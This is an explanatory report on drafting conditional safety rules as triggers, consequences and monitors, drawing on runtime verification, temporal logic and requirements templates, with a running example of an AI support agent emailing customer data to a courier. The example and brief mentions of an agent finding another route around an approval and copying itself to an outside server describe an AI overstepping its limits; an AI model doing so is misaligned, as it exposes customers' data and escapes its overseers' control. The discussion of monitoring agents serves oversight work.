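# Writing safety rules as triggers and consequences, and what makes them checkable

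## Conditional safety rules and what it means to check one

A conditional safety rule is a rule of the form "if this situation arises, this response must follow". Companies write such rules for their staff and their software, legislators write them into statutes, and AI developers write them for their own models. A company that uses AI agents might adopt this one:

> Before an agent sends customer data outside the company, a manager must approve the transfer, and the privacy office must be told within 24 hours, unless the customer asked for it.

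Here, an AI agent is a language model that calls tools, which are programs for tasks such as sending an email, querying a database or moving a file. The model writes commands as part of its text output, and the surrounding software carries them out.

The clause sounds precise. It has a named approver, a deadline and a single exception. But suppose that a retailer's support agent leaves this record behind:

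| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:12 | The support manager instructs the agent in writing to sort out the late parcels with the courier that day |
| Tuesday 09:40 | A customer writes in, asking the company to do whatever it takes to find her order |
| Tuesday 16:10 | The agent emails the courier a spreadsheet of 40 order numbers with postcodes |
| Wednesday 15:00 | The privacy office receives its automatic daily summary, with the line "1 external email, courier" |

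One careful reviewer finds that the agent kept the clause, because the manager's instruction to deal with the courier surely covers giving the courier what it needs, and the privacy office heard about the email 22 hours and 50 minutes after it went out. An equally careful reviewer finds two breaches. The manager approved a task but never saw the spreadsheet. The summary did not mention customer data, and it arrived almost six hours late if the 24 hours run from the supposed approval at 09:12. Someone else could argue that the clause never applied, because a courier under contract is not "outside the company" or because an order number and a postcode identify nobody. The exception might cover one of the 40 customers, who did ask for something, but probably not for this disclosure.

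These people all read the record correctly, but they disagree about what the words of the clause cover. A more detailed log would not settle most of their disagreement.

### Events, triggers and verdicts

Paton and Díaz's *Active Database Systems*, a 1999 survey of databases that react to changes, defines an *event* as something that happens at a point in time, such as the agent's email. A *trace* is the time-ordered record of events that someone uses to judge a rule; the table above is a trace with four events. Events can also come from the clock. Paton and Díaz list fixed dates, intervals counted from another event (ten days after a sale of shares, say) and recurring days, and some of the rule languages they describe can detect that something did *not* happen within an interval. The customer-data clause needs this ability because no log has an entry for the privacy office failing to hear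 about a transfer. A checker can learn of the failure only by checking 24 hours later and finding no notice.

A *predicate* is a test that returns true, false or sometimes "unknown" for a recorded situation. A program can evaluate the predicate "The recipient's address is outside the company's domain" from an email's header. "The attachment contains customer data" is a *semantic predicate*, because its value depends on what the contents mean. Much of the dispute over the courier's spreadsheet is about semantic predicates.

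The *trigger* is the full condition under which the rule applies. It consists of an event (the agent sends something), any further conditions (what it sends is customer data, and the destination is outside the company) and the absence of any exception. The *consequence* is what the rule then requires, including who must do it and by when. In the clause, a manager must approve the transfer beforehand. Someone must also notify the privacy office, but the clause does not specify who.

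Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a *monitor* as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". In this report, the word also covers a person who does the same job. The *verdict* on a rule can be kept, broken or undecided. Undecided is often correct. At 16:11 on Tuesday, a minute after the email, nobody can know whether the privacy office will hear of it in time. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring with incomplete information, builds monitors with the same three verdicts: "true" when the observations so far guarantee that the requirement holds, "false" when they guarantee that it fails, and a question mark otherwise.

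### What "checkable" means

A rule is *checkable* if a party other than its author can reach the verdict the author would, using evidence that will actually exist.

Bollig gives several small examples that show why the condition about evidence matters. In each, an error occurs inside a system and the observer cannot see it directly. In one system, the error always produces a visible signal two steps later, so an observer who sees the signal knows that the error happened. In another, a run with the error and a run without it look identical from outside, so no monitor can tell them apart. In a third, intermediate system, the signal always comes eventually but may take arbitrarily long.

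Suppose a manager approves transfers by nodding across the desk. If she always files a ticket straight afterwards, an auditor can infer the nod from the ticket. If she never files one, a week in which she approved every transfer leaves the same records as a week in which she approved none, so the approval half of the clause can't be checked, however precisely it is worded. If she files tickets whenever she gets round to it, the lack of a ticket on Friday doesn't show whether she approved a transfer on Tuesday.

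Evidence that exists only in principle is not much better than none. Bail (2008), in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, describes a 1993 IEEE standard under which a software requirement is verifiable if a "cost-effective finite process" exists for showing that the software meets it. By that standard, the clause is not verifiable if the company deletes its email logs after 30 days, or if reading them would take a team of lawyers a year.

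Someone other than the author should check a rule, because the author can always consult what she meant, so her own verdict doesn't test the text. Accountants who give formal opinions on matters other than financial statements work on the same principle. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000 (July 2020)*, the British standard for such work, the accountant in an assurance engagement gathers evidence to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the matter. Before accepting the job, the accountant must determine that the claim can be checked, which means, among other things, that the criteria are suitable, that the intended users will have access to them, and that the necessary evidence is likely to be obtainable. If a precondition is missing and nobody can fix it, the accountant must turn the engagement down unless the law requires it.

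Guidance on suitable criteria from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, comes close to the definition above. Reliable criteria allow similarly qualified practitioners, in similar circumstances, to reach reasonably consistent evaluations, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. For laws and regulations, ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different presentations of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under the text. A text that allows this, as the customer-data clause does on a four-line trace, is probably too vague to serve as a criterion.

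Consistency between checkers is not quite enough. Two auditors will agree perfectly if both identify customer data by looking for an "@" sign, but both will then pass the courier's spreadsheet. ICAEW gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator measures by counting complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by counting repeat purchases in the three months after a first purchase. Both counts are repeatable, but they can give opposite results. The definition is tied to the verdict of the rule's author because consistency cannot show which measure the author had in mind.

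Rule authors often have no verdict on a particular case. Whoever drafted the customer-data clause may never have thought about couriers. If so, an auditor has no verdict to match, and the rule is not checkable for couriers until someone with authority decides. ICAEW describes a remedy for loose regulations that would also suit safety rules. Management writes a "basis of preparation", a document that records how it has applied the regulation to its own business and why, and the accountant then reports against the regulation and the document together. For the customer-data clause, one page might be enough to state which database fields count as customer data, which contractors count as outside, what form an approval takes, and when the 24 hours start.

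That page should be written before the rule takes effect. NASA's handbook for software engineers says one reason to plan verification is that planning helps identify requirements nobody can verify and propose revisions. Anyone who had gone through the clause asking which record would settle each word would have found the courier problem before it came up in an incident review.

Checkability is also a matter of degree, and it can differ between parts of the same rule. The 24-hour limit is highly checkable once the company has fixed when the period starts, but people may always disagree about whether some borderline cases count as "customer data".

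### Checking, enforcing and the merits of a rule

Checking a rule means reaching a verdict, while enforcing it means acting on that verdict, for instance by blocking the email. Leucker and Schallhart say that runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run, deals only with detecting violations or satisfactions and typically doesn't change the program's behaviour. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, also treat runtime verification and runtime enforcement as different techniques, although both start from a verdict on a single execution.

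Leucker and Schallhart show how the two fit together using the example of a web server that must release documents only to logged-in users. A monitor detects a request from someone who has not logged in, and a separate piece of code responds by showing the login screen. The same arrangement would work for the approval half of the customer-data clause. If a program between the agent and its email tool found no approval on record, it would hold the message and ask the manager. The arrangement would not work for the notice to the privacy office, because that duty can't be called broken until a day after the data has left. Software can send a reminder at hour 20 or send the notice itself, but it cannot fulfil the duty by blocking an action.

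The separation also matters for errors. If a monitor wrongly flags the courier's spreadsheet, a reviewer loses ten minutes when the monitor can only report, but 40 parcels stay missing for another day when it can block. A company could therefore reasonably trust a predicate for reporting but not for blocking.

Contracts add a complication because they often include penalties for violating their own terms. The definition Leucker and Schallhart adopt covers these penalties as well as obligations, rights and prohibitions. A party that violates an obligation and then pays the agreed penalty is still, in a sense, acting according to the contract. Leucker and Schallhart say a party "breaks" the contract only if it neither performs nor pays. A monitor for such an agreement must therefore distinguish a late notice that breaks the contract from one that only triggers a penalty.

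Checking a rule does not show whether it is wise. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that verification and validation of health care software can trace its requirements back to those of the whole system, but do not show that the system requirements are correct. A rule that every agent must write "ok" in a log before each email would be easy to check but would protect nobody. "Agents must respect customers' privacy" is a good aim, but two reviewers could argue indefinitely about whether an agent had met it. Holden Karnofsky also separates these questions in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, on if-then commitments, which are promises by AI developers to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. He writes that whether any particular commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risks.

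People under pressure to make a rule checkable tend to base it on whatever is easy to count, and repeat purchases are easier to count than satisfaction.

### Where the form comes from

Database researchers developed the best-known technical version of the if-then rule in the late 1980s. An ordinary database acts only when it receives a command. Paton and Díaz illustrate the drawback with a railway that wants to add a coach to a train if, a month before departure, the number of spare seats falls below a threshold. The railway can build the check into every booking program, but then a single policy is spread across many programs. Or it can run a separate program that checks the seat count at intervals. Checking too often wastes computing time, and checking too rarely means the coach is added after the railway has turned customers away.

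The answer was to put the reaction inside the database. McCarthy and Dayal (1989), in *The Architecture Of An Active Data Base Management System*, describe a project called HiPAC, whose researchers proposed *event-condition-action rules* for the purpose. When the event occurs, the database evaluates the condition, and if the condition is true it carries out the action. One of the rules in Paton and Díaz's survey is for air-traffic control:

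- Event: an aircraft's recorded position changes.
- Condition: some other aircraft is now less than 5,000 units of distance away, and was more than 5,000 away before the change.
- Action: send a message to the controller.

Without the comparison with the old position, the rule would fire again at every update for as long as the two aircraft stayed close.

In an event-condition-action rule, the event and condition together correspond to a trigger, and the action to a consequence. But such a rule instructs a machine, which carries it out. A safety rule is usually addressed to somebody who might not comply, such as a manager in a hurry or an agent that has found another route to the courier. Someone therefore has to judge afterwards whether what happened complied with the rule, and the method for doing this comes from runtime verification. It grew out of model checking, a technique that examines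 every possible run of a system in a mathematical model. Runtime verification examines only the run that took place, so it also works on systems that have no available mathematical model, including large language models. More recently, AI policy adopted the conditional form in the if-then commitments that Karnofsky describes, which bind companies.

### Rules on running systems and rules on organisations

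The same rule can bind a program and an institution, but checking it is very different in each case. Leucker and Schallhart distinguish online monitoring, which checks an execution as it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks recorded executions. A program that guards an agent's email tool is an online monitor. It has perhaps milliseconds before the delay becomes a nuisance, it can use only the trace up to that moment, and it cannot ask the manager what she meant at 09:12. It must also use few resources, because it runs as part of the system it monitors. Leucker and Schallhart warn that a monitor on the same machine can alter the behaviour it observes, particularly where exact timing matters.

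By contrast, an auditor who asks in December whether the company followed the clause all year has months to work, thousands of transfers to examine and people to interview. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the Financial Reporting Council's standard requires her to work out what further steps would resolve the matter. She also states how much assurance her conclusion gives. "Reasonable assurance" supports an opinion on the matter itself, while "limited assurance" supports only a finding on whether anything came to her attention that suggests a material misstatement. The program at the email tool can't qualify its decision in this way, because it can only send the message or hold it.

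The program and the auditor both have to judge what counts as "customer data", and they will do it differently. The program's test finishes in milliseconds and is likely to be cruder than a judgement the auditor reaches over an afternoon, so the program may release a spreadsheet in March that the auditor marks as a breach nine months later. A company that wants to use one rule for both has to decide in advance which judgement takes precedence.

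For rules on organisations, even checking whether the trigger has occurred can take months. Karnofsky's primer gives the example of an AI model becoming able to guide a novice through building a weapon. Unlike an agent's email, this isn't recorded in a log with a timestamp, so somebody has to test for it. The more realistic tests he describes, in which study participants attempt comparable but harmless laboratory tasks, are expensive and slow.

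## Splitting a clause into its parts

The reviewers of the courier email disagreed partly because the customer-data clause combines half a dozen tests in one sentence. Splitting the sentence into those tests shows how many decisions the author left to the reader, though it doesn't define "customer data".

Engineers who turn laws into software requirements have split clauses into parts for years. *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements* (Breaux and Antón, 2008) does this for the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US law on medical records. For each sentence, it records who acts, what they do, whether the text permits, requires or forbids it, what information it concerns, who receives the information and for what purpose. It then uses words such as "if", "except" and "unless" to find the conditions. Two people working together took about 55 hours to analyse 55 pages, and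 they identified 300 rules and 1,894 constraints. *Using Production Rules to Aid Security Requirements Acquisition from Legal Texts* (Maxwell and Antón) turns four sections of the same law into if-then statements that a program can query.

For a safety rule, the work comes down to seven steps:

1. Find the event, which is usually a verb for something that happens at a particular moment.
2. List the further conditions that must hold for the rule to apply.
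3. List the exceptions, and note which duties each one lifts.
4. Name the party that owes each duty.
5. Describe the response, meaning what would count as doing the duty.
6. Give the deadline, including the moment from which the time runs.
7. For every entry so far, name the record that would settle it.

For the customer-data clause, the steps might produce this:

| Part | In the clause | Evidence |
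|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent sends a message or file | Log of the agent's tool calls |
| Further conditions | It contains customer data, and the recipient is outside the company | The attachment; a list of the company's domains and contractors |
| Exception | The customer asked for the transfer | The customer's message |
| Party | Approval: the agent, which must not send without one. Notice: the support team | The account that sent the data; the team's job description |
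| Response | A manager approves the transfer; the privacy office receives a notice about it | Approval ticket; the privacy office's inbox |
| Deadline | Approval before sending; notice within 24 hours of sending | Timestamps on the log, ticket and notice |

The row for the party needed the most correction. Grammatically, "a manager must approve the transfer" puts a duty on the manager, but nobody would say a manager who refuses has broken the rule. The duty belongs to the agent, or to the company that runs it. For the notice, "the support team" is a guess that the company would have to confirm.

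A clause may also need splitting at its conjunctions. Maxwell and Antón split any legal sentence containing an "or" into separate rules, one for each alternative. "And" can be ambiguous. Breaux and Antón describe a provision that allows an organisation to disclose eight kinds of information, such as name and date of birth, joined by "and". A software designer has one case to handle if "and" means all eight together, but 255 if it allows any selection. In the customer-data clause, "and" joins two duties that fall on different parties at different times, so they are easier to check as two rules.

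### The trigger, the consequence mapping and the monitor

The result of the split is a triple (T, C, M). The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for a trace.

- T is the trigger. It takes a trace up to and including some event, and returns true, false or unknown, depending on whether that event makes the rule apply.
- C is the consequence mapping. For each situation in which T is true, it returns the permitted responses with their deadlines.
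- M is the monitor. It takes a trace and returns kept, broken or undecided.

In the courier example, τ is the record up to 16:10 on Tuesday, when the agent sent the spreadsheet. If the company counts postcodes with order numbers as customer data and couriers as outsiders, and no exception applies, then T(τ) is true. C(τ) then contains an approval from before 16:10 on Tuesday together with a notice by 16:10 on Wednesday. It could contain several alternatives, such as a notice by email or by ticket.

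M follows from T and C, and it checks the trace event by event. If T is true for an event, M checks for a response that C permits; otherwise, no response is required. The rule is kept for that event if a complete response occurs in time, and broken if a deadline passes without one. Until then, the verdict is undecided. If the rule is broken for any event, the verdict on the whole trace is "broken".

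M can sometimes reach a verdict even when T is unknown. Suppose it is unclear whether order numbers are customer data, but the manager approved the spreadsheet and the privacy office heard about it an hour later. The rule was kept whether or not they are. A company that finds a semantic predicate hard to settle can therefore avoid the argument by complying in doubtful cases, as long as getting approval takes little effort. If the approval is missing, M has to return "undecided" until somebody with authority decides what counts as customer data.

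Some rule engines have no value for "unknown". Maxwell and Antón wrote their rules in Prolog, a programming language in which a query fails if the program can't derive the fact from its database. If a customer phoned to ask for a transfer and nobody logged the call, a simple Prolog version of the clause would treat the request as never made and report a breach.

### The clause in temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 as a way to state what a program should do over time. In a notation based on his, the clause becomes:

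> □( send(x) ∧ data(x) ∧ outside(x) ∧ ¬asked(x) → ◇⁻approve(x) ∧ ◇≤24h notify(x) )

The letter x stands for a transfer, and the formula must hold for every x. The words are predicates. For example, send(x) is true at the moment an agent sends x, and data(x) is true if x contains customer data. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". An arrow statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

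The other symbols describe time. □ means "at every point of the trace", and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point". *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks AI agents' tool calls against rules of this kind, uses ◇⁻ in the same way. ◇≤24h means "at some point in the next 24 hours". It requires a timed extension of standard linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not the time between them.

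The full formula means that whenever an agent sends a transfer that contains customer data, goes outside the company and was not requested by the customer, an approval of that transfer came earlier and a notice about it follows within 24 hours. The left side of the arrow is the trigger T, and the right side is the consequence C. The monitor M is any procedure that evaluates the formula on a trace.

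Writing the formula required two choices that the English sentence leaves open. The exception is on the left of the arrow, so a customer's request lifts both duties. The x in approve(x) is the same as in send(x), so only an approval of that transfer counts.

Suppose the retailer's agent leaves this record, and everyone agrees that all three transfers contain customer data and go outside the company:

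| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | A manager approves transfer A, a list of returns for the courier |
| Monday 10:05 | The agent sends A |
| Monday 10:20 | The agent notifies the privacy office of A |
| Tuesday 11:00 | A customer asks the company to send her order history to her accountant |
| Tuesday 11:10 | The agent sends the order history, transfer B |
| Thursday 09:00 | The agent sends the courier 12 new addresses, transfer C |
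| Thursday 09:15 | The agent notifies the privacy office of C |

By Friday at noon every deadline has passed. Transfer A complies on any reading. The verdicts on B and C are these:

| "Unless" lifts … | Approval must be of this transfer | Any earlier approval suffices |
|---|---|---|
| both duties | B kept, C broken | B kept, C kept |
| only the notice | B broken, C broken | B kept, C kept |
| only the approval | B broken, C broken | B broken, C kept |

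So the record contains no breach, one breach or two, and nobody has yet argued about what any of the nouns mean.

Each of the three readings of "unless" has some support. The comma before "unless" suggests that it applies to everything earlier in the sentence. The notice is the nearest duty, which suggests that "unless" applies only to the notice. The purpose of the rule might favour lifting only the approval, since a customer's request can replace a manager's permission, but the privacy office would still want to know where the data went. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity in legal and technical documents, lists the precedence of "and" and "or" and the position of "only" among the sources of trouble in wording that seems clear. An "unless" after an "and" causes the same kind of problem.

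Splitting the formula in two makes the choice visible. If a request lifts only the notice, the clause becomes:

> □( send(x) ∧ data(x) ∧ outside(x) → ◇⁻approve(x) )
>
> □( send(x) ∧ data(x) ∧ outside(x) ∧ ¬asked(x) → ◇≤24h notify(x) )

The author now has to decide, for each formula, whether ¬asked(x) belongs in it.

In a long document, exceptions multiply this work. Under HIPAA, a health care provider that agrees to restrict the use of a patient's records must keep to the agreement, except when the patient needs emergency treatment. Breaux and Antón found that this one exception sets four priorities among five rules. They counted 58 exceptions in the Privacy Rule and more than 12,205 priorities between rules that follow from them. Few companies' agent policies are likely to be that complicated, but a ten-page policy that ends with a general "except in emergencies" has the same problem on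 a smaller scale.

The choice about approvals probably matters more. If any earlier approval suffices, the manager's click on Monday morning permits every transfer the agent will ever make. No one would write such a rule on purpose, but it is easy to write by accident, because a log that records "approval: yes" without saying what the manager approved can't support any stricter check. Li and colleagues give an example from software for self-driving cars. An agent processes dashcam video by estimating the camera's own motion and then using the estimate to pick out moving objects. One rule says that an artifact that needs validation must pass it before another step uses it:

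> □( reqVal(x) ∧ consume(x) → ◇⁻valid(x) )

In the run they describe, the agent used the motion estimate without validating it, and a checker later passed the finished output. That check satisfied a different rule, which requires validating outputs before handing them over. It couldn't satisfy this one, because x is the motion estimate on both sides of the arrow.

### Absence, precedence and response

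Most rules about order fit a handful of shapes. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources in the late 1990s, in fields from avionics to databases, and sorted them by hand. They matched 511 of these, or 92%, to their list of patterns. Three of the patterns cover much of what safety rules need:

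| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never happens | □¬P | No agent ever emails a password |
| Precedence | P does not happen before S has happened | ¬P W S | No customer data leaves before an approval |
| Response | An S follows every P | □(P → ◇S) | A notice to the privacy office follows every transfer |

The formulas come from *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page for the patterns. ◇ without a time limit means "now or at some later point". W means "weak until", so ¬P W S means that P stays false until S becomes true, or throughout if S never does.

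The precedence formula is the lax reading of the approval duty because it places no further limit on P once S has happened. Dwyer and colleagues warn that precedence and response don't pair events one to one, so a rule writer who wants one approval per transfer has to add that requirement.

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the trace over which it must hold. The scope can be the whole trace, the part before or after some event, the part between two events, or the part after one event until another. The last two differ when the second event never happens. Suppose a company rules that agents must not share a customer's data between the moment she withdraws consent and the moment she renews it. If she never renews it, the "between" scope gives her no protection, while the "after … until" scope protects her indefinitely.

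Of the 555 specifications, 245 were responses and only 26 were precedences. More than half came from the researchers, their collaborators and their students, so the exact shares may not mean much, though the most common patterns ranked in the same order among the rest. Rules for AI agents may well lean more towards precedence, since an approval is most useful before the data has been sent. The survey also found about ten plainly wrong specifications from people who wrote formulas for a living or were studying how to. In each, the formula either didn't match the accompanying prose or made no sense.

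The difference between response and precedence is also the difference between "if" and "only if". "The agent sends the file if a manager approves it" is a response rule, in which approval must lead to sending. "The agent sends the file only if a manager approves it" is a precedence rule. An agent that never sends anything breaks the "if" rule once a manager approves a file and the time to send it runs out, but it never breaks the "only if" rule. An agent that sends every file without asking satisfies the "if" rule but breaks the "only if" rule whenever it sends an unapproved file. People often write "if" when they mean "only if", and a human colleague will usually guess what they meant, but a program will not.

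### Sentence templates

Few policy authors will ever write a □. Two methods from aerospace get much of the benefit from restricted English.

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, comes from Rolls-Royce. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, published it in 2009 after working on the certification rules for aircraft engines. The general form is optional preconditions, an optional trigger, the name of the system, "shall", and the response. A keyword marks the type:

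| Type | Keyword | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | none | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed |
| Event | When | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the system shall switch it on |
| State | While | While the aircraft is in flight, the system shall keep fuel flow above a minimum |
| Unwanted situation | If … then | If the airspeed reading is faulty, then the system shall use modelled airspeed |
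| Optional feature | Where | Where the engine has overspeed protection, the system shall test it before dispatch |

In EARS, the customer-data clause turns into two sentences:

- If no manager has approved a transfer of customer data, then the agent shall not send it outside the company.
- When an agent has sent customer data outside the company, the support team shall notify the privacy office within 24 hours.

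EARS has no keyword for "unless", so the rule writer has to put "that the customer did not ask for" in one sentence or both, and that choice sets the scope of the exception.

In their case study, Mavin and colleagues rewrote 36 engine requirements as 47, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. By their count, no untestable requirements remained. Ambiguity and vagueness decreased, but some remained. They caution that the sample was small and that judging vagueness is subjective. The EARS templates improve a sentence's structure, but they don't make a term like "customer data" any less vague.

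NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, goes further and translates each sentence into temporal logic. Its restricted English, called FRETISH, has fields in a fixed order. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe the current version, in which the fields are scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The notice duty might read:

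> upon external_transfer & !customer_asked Support_Team shall within 24 hours satisfy privacy_office_notified

Here "&" means "and" and "!" means "not". *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) gives a similar sentence that requires a robot's high power consumption in strong wind to come down within 10 seconds. FRET turns that sentence into a specification for Ogma, a monitoring tool. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), engineers have used FRET in aerospace, robotics and medical devices.

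In FRETISH, "upon" triggers a rule when a condition changes from false to true, while "whenever" applies the rule at every moment the condition is true. If the agent sends one spreadsheet at 16:10 and another at 16:11, and external_transfer stays true in between, "upon" triggers the rule only once. If the author leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", and no finite record can show that someone has failed to do something eventually.

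FRET also distinguishes two meanings of "only" that EARS leaves to the reader. In EARS, the system must produce the response "if and only if" the preconditions and trigger are true. This defines when the response is compulsory, but a system that also produces it at other times has not obviously violated the requirement. In FRETISH, the scope "only in" a given mode means that the requirement should hold in that mode and should *not* hold outside it. A company presumably wants the EARS meaning for notices to the privacy office, since an unnecessary notice does little harm, but it might want the stricter meaning for opening a customer's medical file.

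*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that FRET has no way to say "for every x", and that 7 of 28 requirements for a robotic rover needed extra variables. The FRETISH sentence above has the same weakness because privacy_office_notified doesn't identify the transfer, so a notice about Monday's transfer might count for Thursday's.

Farrell and colleagues also found that splitting brings out requirements nobody had written down. An industrial partner gave them 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller, and they ended up with 42. The other 28 came from talking to the partner's experts and from reading the test cases.

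### Rules whose trigger never fires

If the left side of the arrow never becomes true, the rule holds on the whole trace, whatever anyone did. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and a record of it is *vacuous compliance*. A retailer whose agents have no access to email complies with the customer-data clause in this way. A retailer whose monitor wrongly lists every recipient as internal will also get a perfect report, even if its agents send customer data outside the company.

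Adding percentages makes the problem easier to miss. For this reason, Mavridou and colleagues put FRETISH's probability field after the condition, having considered putting it at the start of the sentence, where it would cover the whole conditional. For example, an agent might send customer data outside on one day in a hundred and never notify anybody. It would satisfy the requirement "with probability at least 0.95, if the agent sends data on a given day, the privacy office is notified", because there is nothing to report on the other 99 days. It would fail the requirement "if the agent sends data on a given day, then with probability at least 0.95 the privacy office is notified", as it should.

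Model checking, which tries every run of a model, has a routine test for vacuous passes. If a model passes the response rule □(P → ◇S), the engineer replaces the right side with "false" and runs the check again. The new formula, □(P → false), is true only if P never happens, so it is equivalent to the absence rule □¬P. If the model passes this too, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the tool produces a run in which P happens, and the engineer can inspect that run to see how the rule applies. The same substitution can test other parts of a rule. Replacing asked(x) with "false" removes the exception from the customer-data clause, and if the result stays the same, the exception made no difference in that model.

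For a written policy, the nearest equivalent is to report how often the trigger fired alongside the number of breaches. No breaches in 412 transfers is evidence that people follow the rule, but if there were no transfers at all, that is a reason to ask why. An auditor can read a sample of the messages that the monitor passed over to check whether the trigger should have fired. She can also send a made-up customer record to an outside address and see what happens. Before the rule takes effect, its author can try to write one short trace that would trigger it, and if no such trace comes to mind, the rule is probably empty.

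These checks need a log of the decisions in which T came out false, and most systems that only look for breaches don't keep one. Breaux and Antón distinguish a compliant system, which does nothing the regulation forbids, from an accountable one, which can also show which rules applied to each transaction. To be accountable, the retailer with the faulty list of recipients would need a log entry saying "internal, rule does not apply" for every email it treated as internal. A reviewer who saw the courier's address next to those words would quickly find the fault.

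Some rules have triggers that should ideally never fire, such as a rule about what to do when an agent copies itself to an outside server. A count of zero is good news for such a rule, but it gives no evidence that the monitor would notice the copying or that the people on call would respond in time, so the company has to test both with a drill.

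## How to define a trigger

Splitting the customer-data clause produced predicates, such as data(x) and outside(x), but no way to work out their values. For each predicate, the rule writer needs a procedure that gives an answer in every case and uses only information that somebody will have recorded.

### An answer for every case

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) requires the predicates in a monitor to be "effectively computable total functions". A predicate is total if it has a value for every possible input, and effectively computable if a mechanical procedure can find that value in a finite number of steps.

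When a predicate isn't total, the inputs it fails on tend to be unusual ones. Suppose the retailer tests data(x) with a program that searches attachments for names and postcodes from its customer database. The program works well on spreadsheets, but when an agent sends a photograph of a delivery label or a password-protected archive, it crashes or finds no text to search. If the email tool treats a crash as "no match", it sends the archive. "Unknown" is a good value for such files, provided the company has decided what follows from it. The email tool might hold the message, and an auditor might set it aside to read.

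Some triggers sound reasonable but can't be checked in every case. For example, a company might want a rule for any script "that will send customer data", but a result that goes back to Alan Turing shows that no procedure can decide this for every script. The company can instead write "when a script tries to send customer data", which a program can check at the moment of sending. It can also run each script in a test environment for ten minutes, but this misses scripts that send data only after the test ends.

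A predicate also needs a date. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, an overview by Datta, Blocki and colleagues of research on turning privacy law into logic, gives every predicate about a role or an event a time, so that Alice can be a physician on 15 September 2011 but not on the following day. The retailer's courier might lose its contract in June. If outside(x) refers to the day of the email, a program checking in March and an auditor checking in December will get the same answer. If the auditor uses the current list of contractors instead, their answer will differ from the program's.

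Datta and colleagues add that people hold several roles and act in only some of them at any moment. A bank's customer spends most of her time as a parent, a professor or a patient. The retailer's support manager may also shop there. If she emails the agent to have her order history sent to her accountant, the log should record whether she wrote as a manager or as a customer, because otherwise nobody can tell whether her email is an approval or a request.

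### What an observer can infer

The table below lists the three systems with a hidden error that Bollig uses to show the limits of observation. It adds a fourth, in which the error appears only as a gap. In the table, p is a routine signal, r is a different signal, and a dash is a step at which the observer sees nothing.

| Visible record without the error | Visible record with the error | Can the observer infer the error? |
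|---|---|---|
| p p p p p p … | p p p p r r … | Yes, two steps after it happens |
| p p p p p p … | p p p p p p … | Never |
| p p p p p p … | p p – p p p … | Yes, at once |
| p p p p p p … | p p p … p r r … | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

Bollig calls a system *diagnosable* for an error e if the observer always finds out about it in the end. In the notation used for the customer-data clause, with K for "the observer knows that", the requirement is:

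> □( e → ◇ K ◇⁻e )

The observer knows that the error happened if it happened in every run of the system that fits what she has seen so far. A stricter version of the formula replaces ◇ with a fixed number of steps. The systems in the first and third rows meet this version, but the one in the last row does not.

In the third row, the only evidence is a gap, so the observer must know that a step has passed and remember when. A log that stores messages without times or serial numbers would not show the gap. A company can make gaps visible in a similar way by having its email tool write a numbered line every minute. If line 4,112 is missing, something happened to the tool, though in a real system the cause might be a power cut rather than a breach.

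The unlimited delay in the last row is a problem for any rule with a deadline. Suppose a company must warn its customers within 24 hours of someone stealing an employee's password. The theft may leave no sign until the thief logs in, which could be a day or a year later, so the deadline may pass long before anyone can know that the rule applied. Rule writers can avoid this by counting the time from discovery, but then a company that doesn't look for stolen passwords never has to warn anyone. The rule therefore needs a second duty, such as a weekly review of logins.

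Sometimes designers want an event to stay hidden. Bollig defines a system as *opaque* for a secret event if the observer can never know that it occurred. A retailer that deletes customers' messages to protect their privacy may make its system opaque for the event "the customer asked for the transfer", and then nobody can check the exception in the clause. Engineers with a model of a system can test for both properties before the system runs. For a written policy, the author can list the ways the trigger might come true and check whether each would leave a different record from an ordinary day.

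### Vagueness, open texture, minds and might-have-beens

Even a complete log may not be enough for semantic predicates. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates into logic the disclosure rules of HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers customers' financial information. Its examples help to separate four difficulties, which call for different treatment.

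A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases that remain borderline when everyone knows all the facts. If a hospital can't ask an unconscious patient whether he objects to appearing in its directory, HIPAA requires it to give him the chance to object "when it becomes practicable to do so". If he wakes for ten confused minutes, two doctors can agree on every detail of his condition and still disagree about whether asking him was practicable. A stipulated cut-off can settle this. GLBA requires a bank to let customers opt out before it passes on their information, which implies that they need some time to reply, but the clause gives no number of days. DeYoung and colleagues put a constant, c, into the formula for the minimum wait, and somebody has to choose its value.

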